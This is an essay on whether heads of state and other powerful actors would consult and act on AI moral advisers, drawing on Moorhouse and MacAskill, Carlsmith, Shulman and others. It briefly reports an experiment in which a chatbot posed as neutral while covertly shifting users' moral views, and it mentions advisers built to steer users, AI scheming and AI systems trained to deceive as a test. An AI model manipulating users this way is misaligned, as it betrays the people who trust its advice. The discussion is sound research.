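# Whether powerful actors would consult and heed AI moral advisers

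## What the question asks and why the powerful matter most

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives, a few heads of state, company leaders and owners of very large assets may settle questions that no earlier generation could, such as how to divide enormous new resources or what standing to give artificial minds. A powerful actor here is a person or small group whose choices direct a large share of a society's resources or coercive power.

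Such people would also have AI advisers that could reason about ethics as well as any human, and perhaps much better. These advisers could point out where the powerful are mistaken in their values or plans. People disagree about whether the powerful would want to know, and whether they would change course once they knew.

### Moral advice and strategic advice

Philosophers had begun to design machine advisers on ethics before chatbots became common. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup and does not know which bin leads to a recycling plant. The user supplies the value (respect for the environment), and the software gathers the facts and works out which option fits that value best. The same system could find a restaurant for a person who cares about animals. All of its verdicts have the form "if these are your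 principles, then you ought to do x".

That is probably enough for the person with the cup. But a ruler who supplied national conquest as the value would get a verdict of the same form, unless the designers had ruled it out. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that an adviser which takes its principles from the user may become an "echo chamber" for those principles. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that some principles must be out of bounds. Galatolo and colleagues point out that drawing that boundary is already a moral stance, and they prefer a Socratic adviser, a design from the philosophers Lara and Deckers, which lays out the relevant considerations and leaves the user to deliberate.

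Strategic advice is advice on how to reach goals the person asking already has. An AI moral adviser is an AI system asked what ought to be done or valued. The same system can give both strategic and moral advice. A prime minister who asks it how to get a pension reform through parliament wants strategic advice. If she asks whether it is fair to make the young pay for the reform, she is using it as a moral adviser. It may respond with moral correction, telling her that her present values or plans are wrong and why. Or it may give confirming advice, which is chosen or shaped to support what she already wants.

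Moral and factual advice are hard to separate in practice, because many disagreements that look moral are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. An adviser who corrected a leader's factual beliefs could change her policy a good deal without changing her values, so evidence that leaders welcome factual correction is only weak evidence that they would welcome moral correction.

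Consulting means putting a moral question to an adviser who is free to give an unwelcome answer, while heeding means changing a belief or decision because of the advice and giving up something one wanted as a result. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who read AI advice promoting dishonesty lied more and earned more by lying. They followed the advice but gave nothing up, so they did not heed it in this sense. Likewise, a leader who asks an AI whether he may do what he has already planned, and does it when the AI says yes, has not heeded its advice.

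"Consult" and "heed" both assume that humans keep the final decision. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues instead for transferring most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems that reflect on ethics, partly on the grounds that people told an unwelcome moral truth would ignore it. The gain from such a transfer depends partly on how far this is true of the powerful.

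### Two ways of wanting to do right

To explain why anyone would ask to have their values corrected, philosophers distinguish between wanting something *de re* ("of the thing") and wanting it *de dicto* ("of what is said"). *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, illustrates the difference with customers who ask to speak with the manager. It was written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Bob wants to see the manager *de re*, because the manager is his friend, and he would lose interest if somebody else held the job. Another customer has a complaint and wants to see the manager *de dicto*. She wants to see whoever holds the job and will find out who that is.

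Moral motives divide in the same way. Aboodi (2013), in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?*, imagines a man who wants equality for its own sake and doesn't care about morality as such. If morality does require equality, he wants to act morally *de re*, but he would keep promoting equality even if he learned that morality required something else. Someone with a *de dicto* moral motive wants to do whatever is best, even if that differs from what they now believe is best. The man who wants equality has plenty of use for strategic advice on how to get more of it, but hardly any for an adviser who questions whether equality is the right aim. Someone with the *de dicto* motive has a reason to seek out that adviser.

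The philosopher Michael Smith called this motive a fetish. In his view, good people care directly about justice and the well-being of others, and a person who cares about "rightness" in the abstract cares about the wrong thing. Lillehammer (1997) denied both that this concern is fetishistic and that caring about the concrete things is always morally better. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, also disputes Smith's charge.

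Aboodi's reply is the most useful one here because it concerns how people change their minds. He borrows Smith's own case of a voter committed to the libertarian party who is persuaded by an argument that the values behind his commitment were mistaken. It is hard to explain why he took the argument seriously by his attachment to those values, since they were what was in doubt. The natural explanation is that he also wanted to get the matter right, whatever the answer was. Aboodi concludes that good people, by which he means roughly the kind a reasonable parent hopes to raise, must have some de dicto motivation alongside their more concrete concerns. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that most people have much of this motivation, let alone that the people who end up in charge do.

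### Convergence, weighted by power

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the de dicto motive part of a larger hope, which they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Convergence is widespread if most people with power reach roughly the same understanding of what makes the future good, and accurate if that understanding is correct. It is motivational if they then want, to a significant degree, to promote the good de dicto. The hope applies only if nothing, such as extinction or an irreversible early decision, has already blocked a good future. If the hope were sound, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, since the dictator would work out what matters and try to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think such convergence is unlikely.

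The definition refers to people with power because what happens to a resource depends on whoever directs it. If nine people in ten hold a view but together direct a tenth of the resources, their view shapes about a tenth of the outcome, unless they can outvote, out-bargain or obstruct the rest. At present they often can, because governments need votes and employers need workers. If human labour lost its economic value, workers could no longer gain bargaining power by striking.

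Concentration of power also threatens partial convergence, in which some fraction of people, weighted by their power, reach the right view and then trade with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in this outcome. A minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds decently. But this works only if at least one decision-maker holds the view. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a hundred would come to hold it and that decision-makers were drawn at random, which rulers are not. The chance that at least one would hold it is above 99% among five hundred decision-makers, but about 5% among five.

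### Four links and some illustrative arithmetic

For an AI adviser to correct a powerful actor, four things have to happen in order.

1. The actor asks the adviser what ought to be done or valued.
2. The adviser is free to disagree.
3. The advice persuades the actor.
4. The actor acts on it.

Consulting means asking a free adviser. Heeding means being persuaded by the advice and acting on it, and someone can change their belief without letting it affect their decisions.

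Consulting an AI moral adviser seems easier than heeding one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right. But many of them wanted permission, and they were not powerful people.

Users can lose their freedom to disagree with an adviser without noticing. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, worry that a manufacturer might programme an adviser to steer users towards the manufacturer's interests. As safeguards, they suggest certification and a detailed justification for each recommendation. These protect customers from a company, but do less when the customer owns the company or can tell it what to build.

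*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, uses an example about rain to distinguish two forms of persuasion. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. The first belief lasts only as long as she trusts Rahij, while the second rests on her own judgement. Either form can change someone's view without making it more accurate. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to present itself as neutral and to nudge people's ratings of an immoral event up if they had started low on the scale and down if they had started high, regardless of the merits of the case.

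Action is a separate link because people often fail to do what they believe they should. Landes and colleagues give the example of a man who knows he ought to give his surplus money away but keeps spending it on frivolous things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation (2006), moral judgements typically motivate us to some degree, but we do not always behave as we think we ought.

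The following numbers are illustrative and not based on measurement. Each is conditional on the link before it, so 0.3 for freedom means that, among actors who ask, three in ten have an adviser who is free to disagree. Multiplying them gives the chance that moral correction affects a decision.

| Case | Asks | Adviser free | Persuaded | Acts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
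| Every actor asks | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Most advisers are free | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

No single figure in the top row looks hopelessly low, but their product is only 0.06, or about one actor in seventeen. Getting every actor to ask adds very little, because most already ask, whereas tripling the share of free advisers triples the result. If these figures are roughly right, giving every leader an AI adviser matters much less than who decides what the adviser may say.

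The bottom row may overstate the gain. Its 0.5 for persuasion describes actors who had a free adviser under the starting figures, and many of them presumably had one because they were already open to argument. Persuasion may well drop if free advisers also go to actors who would have preferred agreeable ones. If it fell from 0.5 to about 0.17, the whole gain would vanish.

The overall chance of acting on correction also depends on how power is divided. Suppose two actors hold all of a society's resources. One holds 70% and has the 0.06 chance of acting on correction, and the other holds 30% and has the 0.18 chance. Weighted by resources, their average chance is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.096. The unweighted average is 0.12, which is a quarter too high. If they swapped holdings, the weighted average would rise to 0.144, although each actor's own chance would be the same.

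With two people, the gap between the head-count average and the weighted figure is modest. If a million citizens instead share the smaller holder's 30%, each with the 0.18 chance, the head-count average rises to almost exactly 0.18 while the weighted figure stays at 0.096. An opinion survey of that society would overstate the chance nearly twofold. Even the weighted figure holds only if each party governs just its own portion. A ruler with enough coercive power could overrule the citizens entirely, and then only his 0.06 chance would matter.

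### Four answers

People who think about this problem tend to give one of four answers. Some expect the powerful to pick or build advisers who share their outlook. Others expect them to use honest advisers because they are useful. Leaders who came to rely on an AI system for everything else would get its moral views as well. A third group expects the powerful to be persuaded, since a sufficiently able adviser could change the mind of someone who never wanted it changed. A fourth thinks the powerful would listen only if binding rules made them consult an adviser they did not choose and answer what it tells them.

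## The case that the powerful would choose advisers who agree with them

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the fullest case for expecting the powerful to pick advisers who share their outlook, even though they accept nearly all of the optimists' assumptions about how good and plentiful the advice will be. They think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. If moral disagreement lasts only because the subject is too hard for human brains, better brains might end it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine enough computation for one person to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different place.

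Skeptics doubt that powerful people would use AI moral advisers to question their own values. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is fundamentally wrong. Much cleverer advisers need not change this, since a nationalist president could use a superintelligent staff to produce excellent nationalist policy.

Several attitudes would lead powerful people to choose advisers who agree with them. Some people would accept reflection only if it could not lead them away from a starting point they favour, such as environmentalism, a particular religion or an overriding concern for biological humans. They might still take morality seriously in a way, and sincerely consult an AI about it. A devout ruler, for example, could ask it many hard questions about what his faith requires, having ruled out in advance the answer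 that his faith is false.

Other people would refuse to act on ethical reflection at all, at least in parts of their lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine buying a partner's birthday present. You may strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest reflection you would spend the money differently, because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of anyone else's. They add in a footnote that you would not have learned anything new about what the present would do for your partner. Most people would presumably still buy the present, despite what their reflective selves would recommend. A head of state may feel much the same way about her own citizens, so she could reject an adviser's impartial conclusions out of loyalty, without being selfish or stupid. Many philosophers think that partiality towards loved ones is justified, and on their view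 the reflective self is mistaken and the buyer is right to refuse.

Some people only want what is best for themselves. They would take advice on how to get it, but they wouldn't care if every AI adviser agreed about what is good. Extreme wealth might weaken this attitude, if people can satisfy their selfish wants and still have money left, but whether it does is best judged by what rich donors have done.

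Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the outcome is less clear if the wiser version of yourself has time to explain its reasons, but they still expect many people to remain unmoved. An argument that would persuade you after millions of years, with a far better mind, may not persuade you today. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. But the priest lacks background rather than willingness, and a patient teacher might build up that background from things he knows, such as secrets and gossip. The example shows that a good argument can fail to persuade someone who is willing to listen, which is a different problem from unwillingness to listen.

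The essay describes most people as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power", and wanting more of those things. It concludes only that superintelligent advice on its own gives no reason to expect this to change. These claims are about people in general. The essay gives figures on how little of their income billionaires give away, but its only evidence about how powerful people choose their advisers is the remark about politicians.

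### Why politicians' advisers may be a poor guide

The argument relies heavily on the remark about politicians, so it matters why they choose advisers who agree with them. A minister has few advisers and very little time, and hiring a critic leaves her one fewer person to draft the bill. A human adviser who thinks her programme is wicked may leak it or slow it down. She also has no obvious reason to think the critic's moral views are better than hers. And she may feel that voters elected her to carry out a programme, and that she shouldn't hire people to talk her out of it.

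Good AI advisers would weaken the first three reasons. A minister could use one system to draft the bill and another to attack it, at almost no extra cost. An AI has no career in a rival party, although a system with strong views might obstruct her in other ways. The reason about voters would still apply to her, though not to a dictator.

It is harder to say whether an AI's moral views would be better than hers. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog gives maybe a 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, find the correct answers to the big questions of ethics. Even if AIs failed, he thinks they would probably get closer than humans. He considers current models better at philosophy than most undergraduates and somewhat worse than doctoral students.

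He also says the main obstacle is that nobody can check the answers. A president can compare her AI's inflation forecast with actual inflation, but she has no such test for its views on how many people there should be. Bentham's Bulldog describes a possible solution, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason by different rules, see which did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to that system. A leader who trusted this procedure would have a reason to listen to a dissenting AI that she never had with a dissenting human. But he accepts that good reasoning in checkable fields may not carry over to ethics, because getting ethics right could depend on starting with the right intuitions. A leader who disliked the AI's answer could always say it had started with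 the wrong ones.

He also proposes that philosophers grade AIs, the improved AIs grade their successors, and so on. Moorhouse, who interviewed him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that this would work well enough.

Asking philosophers what would be best is already pretty easy, as Bentham's Bulldog points out in his essay on handing decisions to AI, yet virtually nobody does it. This suggests that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. But philosophers disagree so much that a busy person might reasonably expect little from them. A leader who never asks may dislike moral advice, or she may think the advice on offer is worthless. Only in the second case would better advice change her habits. Experiments on whether people choose sources that agree with them help a little in telling the two cases apart.

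The comparison with human advisers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It still counts for something, because a ruler who is unwilling to change his initial views won't be persuaded by a better adviser.

### A dilemma about moral motivation

Moorhouse and MacAskill separately argue that if there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks about them, as moral realism holds, the correct moral view may be far from what people now want. It would probably strike most of them as weird or even alien.

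Philosophers disagree about whether coming to believe a moral claim would by itself motivate people. Internalists about moral judgement hold that it would. On their view, if you believe that stealing is wrong, you are somewhat more averse to stealing, other things being equal. Externalists deny that moral belief and motivation are necessarily connected. They think you could sincerely come to believe that stealing is wrong and be no less willing to steal.

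If internalists are right, learning the moral truth would motivate you to act against your own interests, so you may prefer not to learn it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something like this happens when people are reluctant to hear a lecture about their duty to give to charity. If externalists are right, you can learn the truth safely, because you may not care. Many people agree that they ought to give more and then don't. On either view, it is unsafe to assume that correct moral beliefs would change what happens, because a powerful actor would either avoid asking or fail to act.

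The internalist half assumes that people can predict when they will hear an unwelcome truth. Someone who avoids the charity lecture knows what the lecturer will say, but a president who asks her AI about a dam may not expect the answer to include an argument about people born a century from now. If internalism is true, that argument will motivate her to some degree as soon as she believes it. To be sure of never hearing such an argument, she would have to avoid many ordinary questions.

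Confidence can also make people careless about what they ask. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people imagine their present views would survive reflection. Someone who believes this has no reason to restrict what her adviser says, since she expects it to agree with her. The essay itself makes a related point in a footnote on collective decisions. Nobody yet knows what they would want after reflection, so people might agree now to follow a reflective process that they would reject after seeing where it led. This is some reason to think that powerful people would consult an honest adviser, at least early on, but it doesn't show that they would heed the advice.

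The externalist half of the dilemma fails if people happen to care about doing right. Externalists deny only that moral belief must motivate, so they can accept that nearly everyone has a standing wish to do what is best. Aboodi argued that good people do have some de dicto motivation of this kind. This half therefore depends on the earlier claim that most people lack such a wish. Moorhouse and MacAskill also allow, in another footnote, that on strong forms of realism people who lack the wish might acquire it while reflecting.

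The dilemma also has its full force only if moral beliefs motivate people completely or not at all. The more strongly they motivate, the more reason a selfish person has to avoid learning them, but the more likely he is to act on any he does learn. Let *m*, between 0 and 1, be the chance that someone acts on an unwelcome moral truth once he knows it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance that he lets himself learn it is 1 − *m*. The chance that he both learns it and acts on it is then *m*(1 − *m*), which is zero when *m* is 0 or 1, but 0.25 when *m* is one half.

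If he could foresee, and so avoid, only half of the unwelcome truths, his chance of learning one would be 1 − *m*/2. The product would then rise with *m*, reaching 0.5 for someone who always acted on what he believed. In this toy model, the result depends heavily on how well the powerful can predict what an honest adviser would tell them. A leader who can have the adviser tested before she talks to it could predict much of what it would say.

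### Disowning a wiser self

The dilemma assumes that there are moral facts to avoid or ignore. Many people doubt this, and some of them think that what is valuable for you depends on what you would value after ideal reflection. On that view, moral correction should be easier to accept, because the adviser would be telling you what you yourself would want after such reflection.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why it may not be easier in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay from his blog Hands and Cities. In one of his simple cases, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Most people in either position could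 recognise themselves in the better-informed version.

A being with full information would need a mind far beyond any human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. It says the appeal is "kind of like happiness" but can't explain it further. The closest short answer to whether the machines are conscious is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies. When he leans towards the puppies, galaxy Joe tells him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he still has to decide whether to trust that process.

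Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of a novel. An altruist learns that the novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He may now think of this as brainwashing, even though he would think of it as a discovery after reading the novel. Carlsmith concludes that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you choose to let them.

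This gives a powerful person a respectable reason to ignore an AI moral adviser. It also gives her a convenient excuse, since she could dismiss any conclusion she disliked as too alien to trust. The excuse is weak when ordinary moral views already support the correction. A ruler who jails journalists doesn't need an AI to see that this is wrong, and his case looks more like Denny's than like galaxy Joe's. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that people first make the moral changes they mind least. The corrections that remain when very capable advisers arrive would therefore tend to be the ones people resist most, and some of those may look a lot like mirrors and light.

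It is hard to argue with a ruler who wants to fix his values now and close off further questions. Carlsmith recognises that some people would prefer this, and that it is tempting to reply that they wouldn't if they had reflected more. But that reply appeals to the authority of a more reflective self, which such a ruler has declined to accept. He can still be wrong if there are moral facts, but if there are none, it is hard to say what his mistake would be.

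### The dictator who works it out

The readers of the Forethought drafts who were hopeful about even a global dictatorship must have expected the dictator to overcome these obstacles. AI advisers could help him a good deal in working out what is valuable, and absolute power would let him bring it about, but it is doubtful whether he would come to want it.

Very different minds might come to value the same things if having a really good experience inclines anyone to believe that it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea but say that nobody should be confident of it. They also doubt the more familiar hope that humans would converge because they share a human nature. Shared preferences seem to them far too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. They expect either almost no convergence or convergence broad enough to include many aliens and AIs. They recommend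 acting mostly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible, because more is at stake if it is. That is a good reason to act on the assumption, but it isn't evidence that a dictator would come to value what is good.

The history of moral change also gives reason to doubt that a global dictator would heed moral advice. In 1890 Wilford Woodruff, president of the Mormon Church, announced a revelation against plural marriage after intense pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Groups who suffered discrimination won changes through protest and strikes as well as persuasion. In cases like these, people with power changed course partly because others could harm their interests if they refused, whereas a global dictator would face only arguments.

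A dictator may be less likely than a president to accept a moral correction, but more likely to act on one he accepts. If he became convinced that, say, farmed animals matter a great deal, he could act immediately, with no voters or farmers to stop him. People who are optimistic about dictators seem to be thinking mainly about this ability to act.

### Handing the decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people would follow AI moral advice. Suppose an AI found that the best future contained an enormous number of people whose lives were barely worth living, an idea philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. He thinks people who learned this probably wouldn't bring that future about. They would probably also ignore advice to make drastic changes for the sake of wild animals or digital minds, just as people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop. If so, he argues, letting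 humans consult AI while they stay in charge would not be enough, and most high-stakes decisions should eventually go to the AIs. He compares human control to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. However, ethics has no test of good judgment as clear as the result of a chess game.

He sets demanding conditions. There would have to be strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, and they would need stable preferences, skill at philosophy, a willingness to revise their values and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. He also wants a period in which humans make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. The people in charge would still have to be willing to listen during that period, so the proposal only postpones the problem of getting them to heed advice.

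The people with the power to approve the transfer are also the people he expects to ignore moral advice. He suggests three reasons they might approve it anyway. Rival parties might each be so sure of being right that they would all agree to let a reflective AI decide, expecting it to side with them. Humans could keep the solar system, where most of what they care about is, and leave distant galaxies to the AIs. And people already accept that future generations will take over with somewhat different values. The first reason is the most plausible, because it relies on the same overconfidence that might lead a ruler to consult an honest adviser. But such a deal wouldn't attract anyone who insists on a protected starting point. Nor, as one reader commented on the Forethought newsletter, would it appeal to the richest people in the world if a fair compromise among all of humanity cost them nearly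 everything they own.

Another reader in the same discussion raised a more serious problem. States and powerful private actors control AI systems far more completely than anyone controls a human being, since they can rewrite the system's whole mind. If AIs could vote, their owners could create huge numbers of them to vote in the owners' interests. One of the safeguards Bentham's Bulldog proposes is to require several companies' AIs to agree before anything happens, but a few conspirators could manipulate them all. An owner could even build a truly virtuous AI, let society hand power to it, and then seize control of it, capturing every institution at once.

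Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a company or a state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so he doesn't favour handing decisions to them. He added that if a state did make its AIs virtuous, it isn't clear what would be wrong with letting them decide. The reader answered that an AI's virtue wouldn't stop someone with access from changing the AI. This seems right, because the reader was asking how to preserve the outcome Bentham's Bulldog wants, and his reply only describes that outcome.

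The same reader thought that, given enough time, the chance of capture approaches 100%. That is true if the yearly risk stays roughly constant. At 1% a year, the chance of capture would reach about 63% over a century. If security improved fast enough for the yearly risk to keep shrinking towards zero, the total risk could stay small. This makes it important to protect the systems in the first years, when the people most able to tamper with them would be those who had just given up power.

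Bentham's Bulldog would like an early hand-off of power to AI to be reversible through a legal process comparable to a constitutional convention. On the podcast, he and Moorhouse discussed whether humans should keep that option or give it up permanently. Either choice creates a problem for his view. If humans can take power back, they are most likely to do so when an AI makes a decision that appals them, which is the kind of decision they would have ignored as advice. If they can't, nobody will be able to remove an AI that is mistaken or that somebody has secretly captured.

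## The case that reliance on useful AI advice would bring moral advice with it

Carl Shulman said in July 2024 that he expects political leaders to follow AI advice because it would help them stay in power. He was speaking on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find careers working on major global problems. He talks mostly about strategic advice and says much less about whether leaders who relied on it would also accept moral correction.

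Shulman argues that leaders need policies that work, or are at least popular, and that some will lose office without them. They therefore have good reason to want an accurate AI adviser, provided they can trust it. Shulman thinks the top leaders of a country like China or the United States could trust theirs, because their own allies or subordinates could build the systems, or at least audit them. AI would also ease a staffing problem, since a president who wants to speed up a programme can rarely find enough people who are both expert and loyal to go through every office that is slowing it down.

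He also imagines a publicly available system, HonestGPT, whose advice everyone knows and recognises as the best estimate. A politician who follows it can point to it to deflect blame if the policy fails. He says one who ignores it and turns out to be wrong would "look much worse to the voters". Once the system had a proven record, ignoring it would look like negligence.

### The pandemic example

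Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than ten trillion dollars of damage. Earlier outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous, and he thinks governments could have justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade on prevention. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. AI working for the national leadership could have pieced together what was happening from scattered reports and warned that an uncontrolled outbreak would badly damage the party's reputation. Local officials could have followed their own AI advisers and cited the advice to protect themselves from blame.

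In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own Covid-19 test and stopped anyone else from testing in the meantime. Shulman thinks a trusted AI would have explained to the president how this could hurt his chances of re-election, and pressed him to overrule the agency. Donald Trump also wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election. If he had asked an AI how to maximise his chances of getting one by then, it would have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. It would also have listed the obstacles, including commissions that went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier.

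In each case the AI appeals to something the leader already wants, such as winning an election or protecting the party. The advice would have saved a great many lives without anyone having to change their values.

Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, asked whether the president's opponents would have used their own AIs to help slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that much of the public would think this horrible, and that such tactics depend on voters blaming the wrong people. He said AI could tell voters who was responsible, and that even if only 5% of them took notice, they could swing an election.

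This reply works when voters would notice the harm and mind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader gains one point of support by ignoring a piece of advice but loses ten if a visible disaster follows. If the chance of disaster is 30%, ignoring the advice loses her three points on average, more than the one she gains, so she does better to follow it. Now suppose the advice is that her policy wrongs foreign labourers, who cannot vote. Even if the policy certainly wrongs them, the chance that she loses ten points over it may be only 2%. Her average loss is then 0.2 points, less than the one she gains, so she does better to ignore the advice.

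### Advisers that rivals could share

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could help whole societies and rival governments act together. He is mainly worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and capabilities rise very fast. He sets three conditions. People must consult AI advisers and trust them. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true. They must also share enough of those methods that different advisers and their users can trust one another's reasoning. If all three conditions hold and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers would warn everybody against it.

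Goldhaber describes two ways this might lead to action. In one, members of the public learn of the danger from their own advisers and realise that everyone else is hearing much the same thing. A large majority then openly opposes the race to build such systems. In the other, every government listens to AI advisers, so each understands the strategic situation and knows that its rivals do too. He thinks this would make dangerous mistakes less likely. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to support a particular policy, since people would then have no reason to trust them.

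He lists many doubts about his own proposal. The advisers might only entrench what each user already believes, it might be too hard to check whether their advice is wise, and many groups would falsely claim to be building truthful AI.

Goldhaber's example, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, also makes agreement easier than it would be on most moral questions. The explosion might harm the leaders themselves, so even a selfish leader with good strategic advice has reason to avoid it, whereas most moral correction concerns harm to somebody else. Goldhaber suggests in a footnote that good methods of reasoning might be enough to produce agreement, citing a theorem by Robert Aumann. Roughly, the theorem shows that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. But it covers only what people believe, not what they want.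 Two governments could agree on every fact about a disputed province, including how its inhabitants would suffer in a war, and each could still want the province for itself.

### From facts to values

Shulman also expects AI to change people's values. In his view, moral positions have often depended on false claims about the world. Defenders of monarchy said that God had given kings a mandate to rule. People who wanted to keep women out of certain professions argued that women did not want to enter them, which Shulman calls absurd, because a ban would then have been pointless. Better reasoning would expose claims like these, and he predicts that "no political or philosophical or religious system or ideology will come out unscathed".

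How much this would affect a powerful actor depends on why he makes the false claim. A king who sincerely believed that God had appointed him might rule differently after learning otherwise, but one who only wanted the throne, and paid scholars to defend his right to it, would probably pay them for a new defence. Shulman mentions such scholars, and also worries that some rulers would have AIs built to protect a doctrine.

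For questions that facts can't settle, Shulman would select rules of reasoning by how well they do on checkable questions, the procedure that Bentham's Bulldog borrowed from him. He would keep the set of rules small, so that nobody can hide the answers they want inside it. He would also have developers train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If even that AI can't convince them of a falsehood, a ruler's propaganda system shouldn't be able to either. One rule he suggests, as a guard against bias, is to ask how you would judge a case if the interested parties swapped political sides. This is also close to an ordinary test of fairness.

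Agreement between rival AI systems might also persuade a leader. Shulman points out that scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived, and he expects AIs trained for accuracy by different parties to agree similarly on factual questions. If a leader's own AI and her opponents' AI both concluded that a policy was unjust, she could hardly attribute that conclusion to one company's politics. However, systems that learned from much the same human writing might have absorbed the same moral mistakes.

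### A minister and her bill

A housing minister might want to clear a district and build new flats. Her bill compensates the owners but not the 4,000 tenants, and she is eight votes short. For two years an AI adviser has counted votes and predicted rebellions for her, almost always correctly. She asks it how to get the bill through. It names ten members who would probably switch in return for a new railway station. It also says that the bill wrongs the tenants, who would lose their homes and get nothing.

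A leader who asks only for strategic advice has not consulted the AI as a moral adviser in the sense used here, but she can still receive moral correction. This is the main attraction of the argument from usefulness, because it covers leaders who would never ask anyone a moral question. How much it would achieve depends on how many such leaders there are. In the earlier illustrative figures, getting everyone to ask added little because most actors already did. If only one in ten would ever ask, getting everyone to ask would multiply the result by ten.

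She might listen for several reasons. Once she relies on the system, she may find it natural to keep doing so when the subject changes, especially since one system handles both subjects and draws on the same knowledge of the district. People also seem to treat intelligence as a sign of good character in machines. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that greatly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those told it had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral.

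That result is less encouraging for Shulman than it first looks. In those two pilots, greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous, while greater morality made it seem more trustworthy. In another pilot, the sign of high intelligence was a breakthrough in vaccine research, which may have made the AI seem kind as well as intelligent. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this example may have confounded the result.

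The minister's practical advice also contained moral judgements. The adviser's list of ways to win eight votes left out bribery and blackmail, though either might have worked. Someone, presumably the developer, had decided that such methods were unacceptable. A forecast of what the bill will cost also depends on whether evictions are included. So she can't entirely avoid moral influence by asking only practical questions. But leaving an option off the list doesn't correct her values, because nobody has told her that she was wrong to want it.

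The strongest objection is that the adviser earned its record by working out how to pass bills the minister had chosen, which gives her little evidence about whether it chooses goals well. Myers and Everett connect this with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong's claim that a highly intelligent system could have more or less any final goal. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems today tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which developers could reduce or leave out. If the minister trusted the adviser's moral advice because it had helped her pass bills, she might be right, but only because someone had trained it well.

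No vote in parliament can confirm what the adviser said about the tenants, but she might still find its arguments convincing. She can meet the tenants, and perhaps she will see the injustice for herself. In that case she was persuaded by the arguments, and the two years of accurate forecasts mattered mainly because they kept her reading.

The minister can also tell the adviser to comment only on the bill's chances, and one line of instruction might be enough. She would still need warning of a scandal, since pictures of evicted families might sink the bill, but she can get that warning by asking what the newspapers will say. The adviser would then predict other people's moral reactions without saying whether those people were right.

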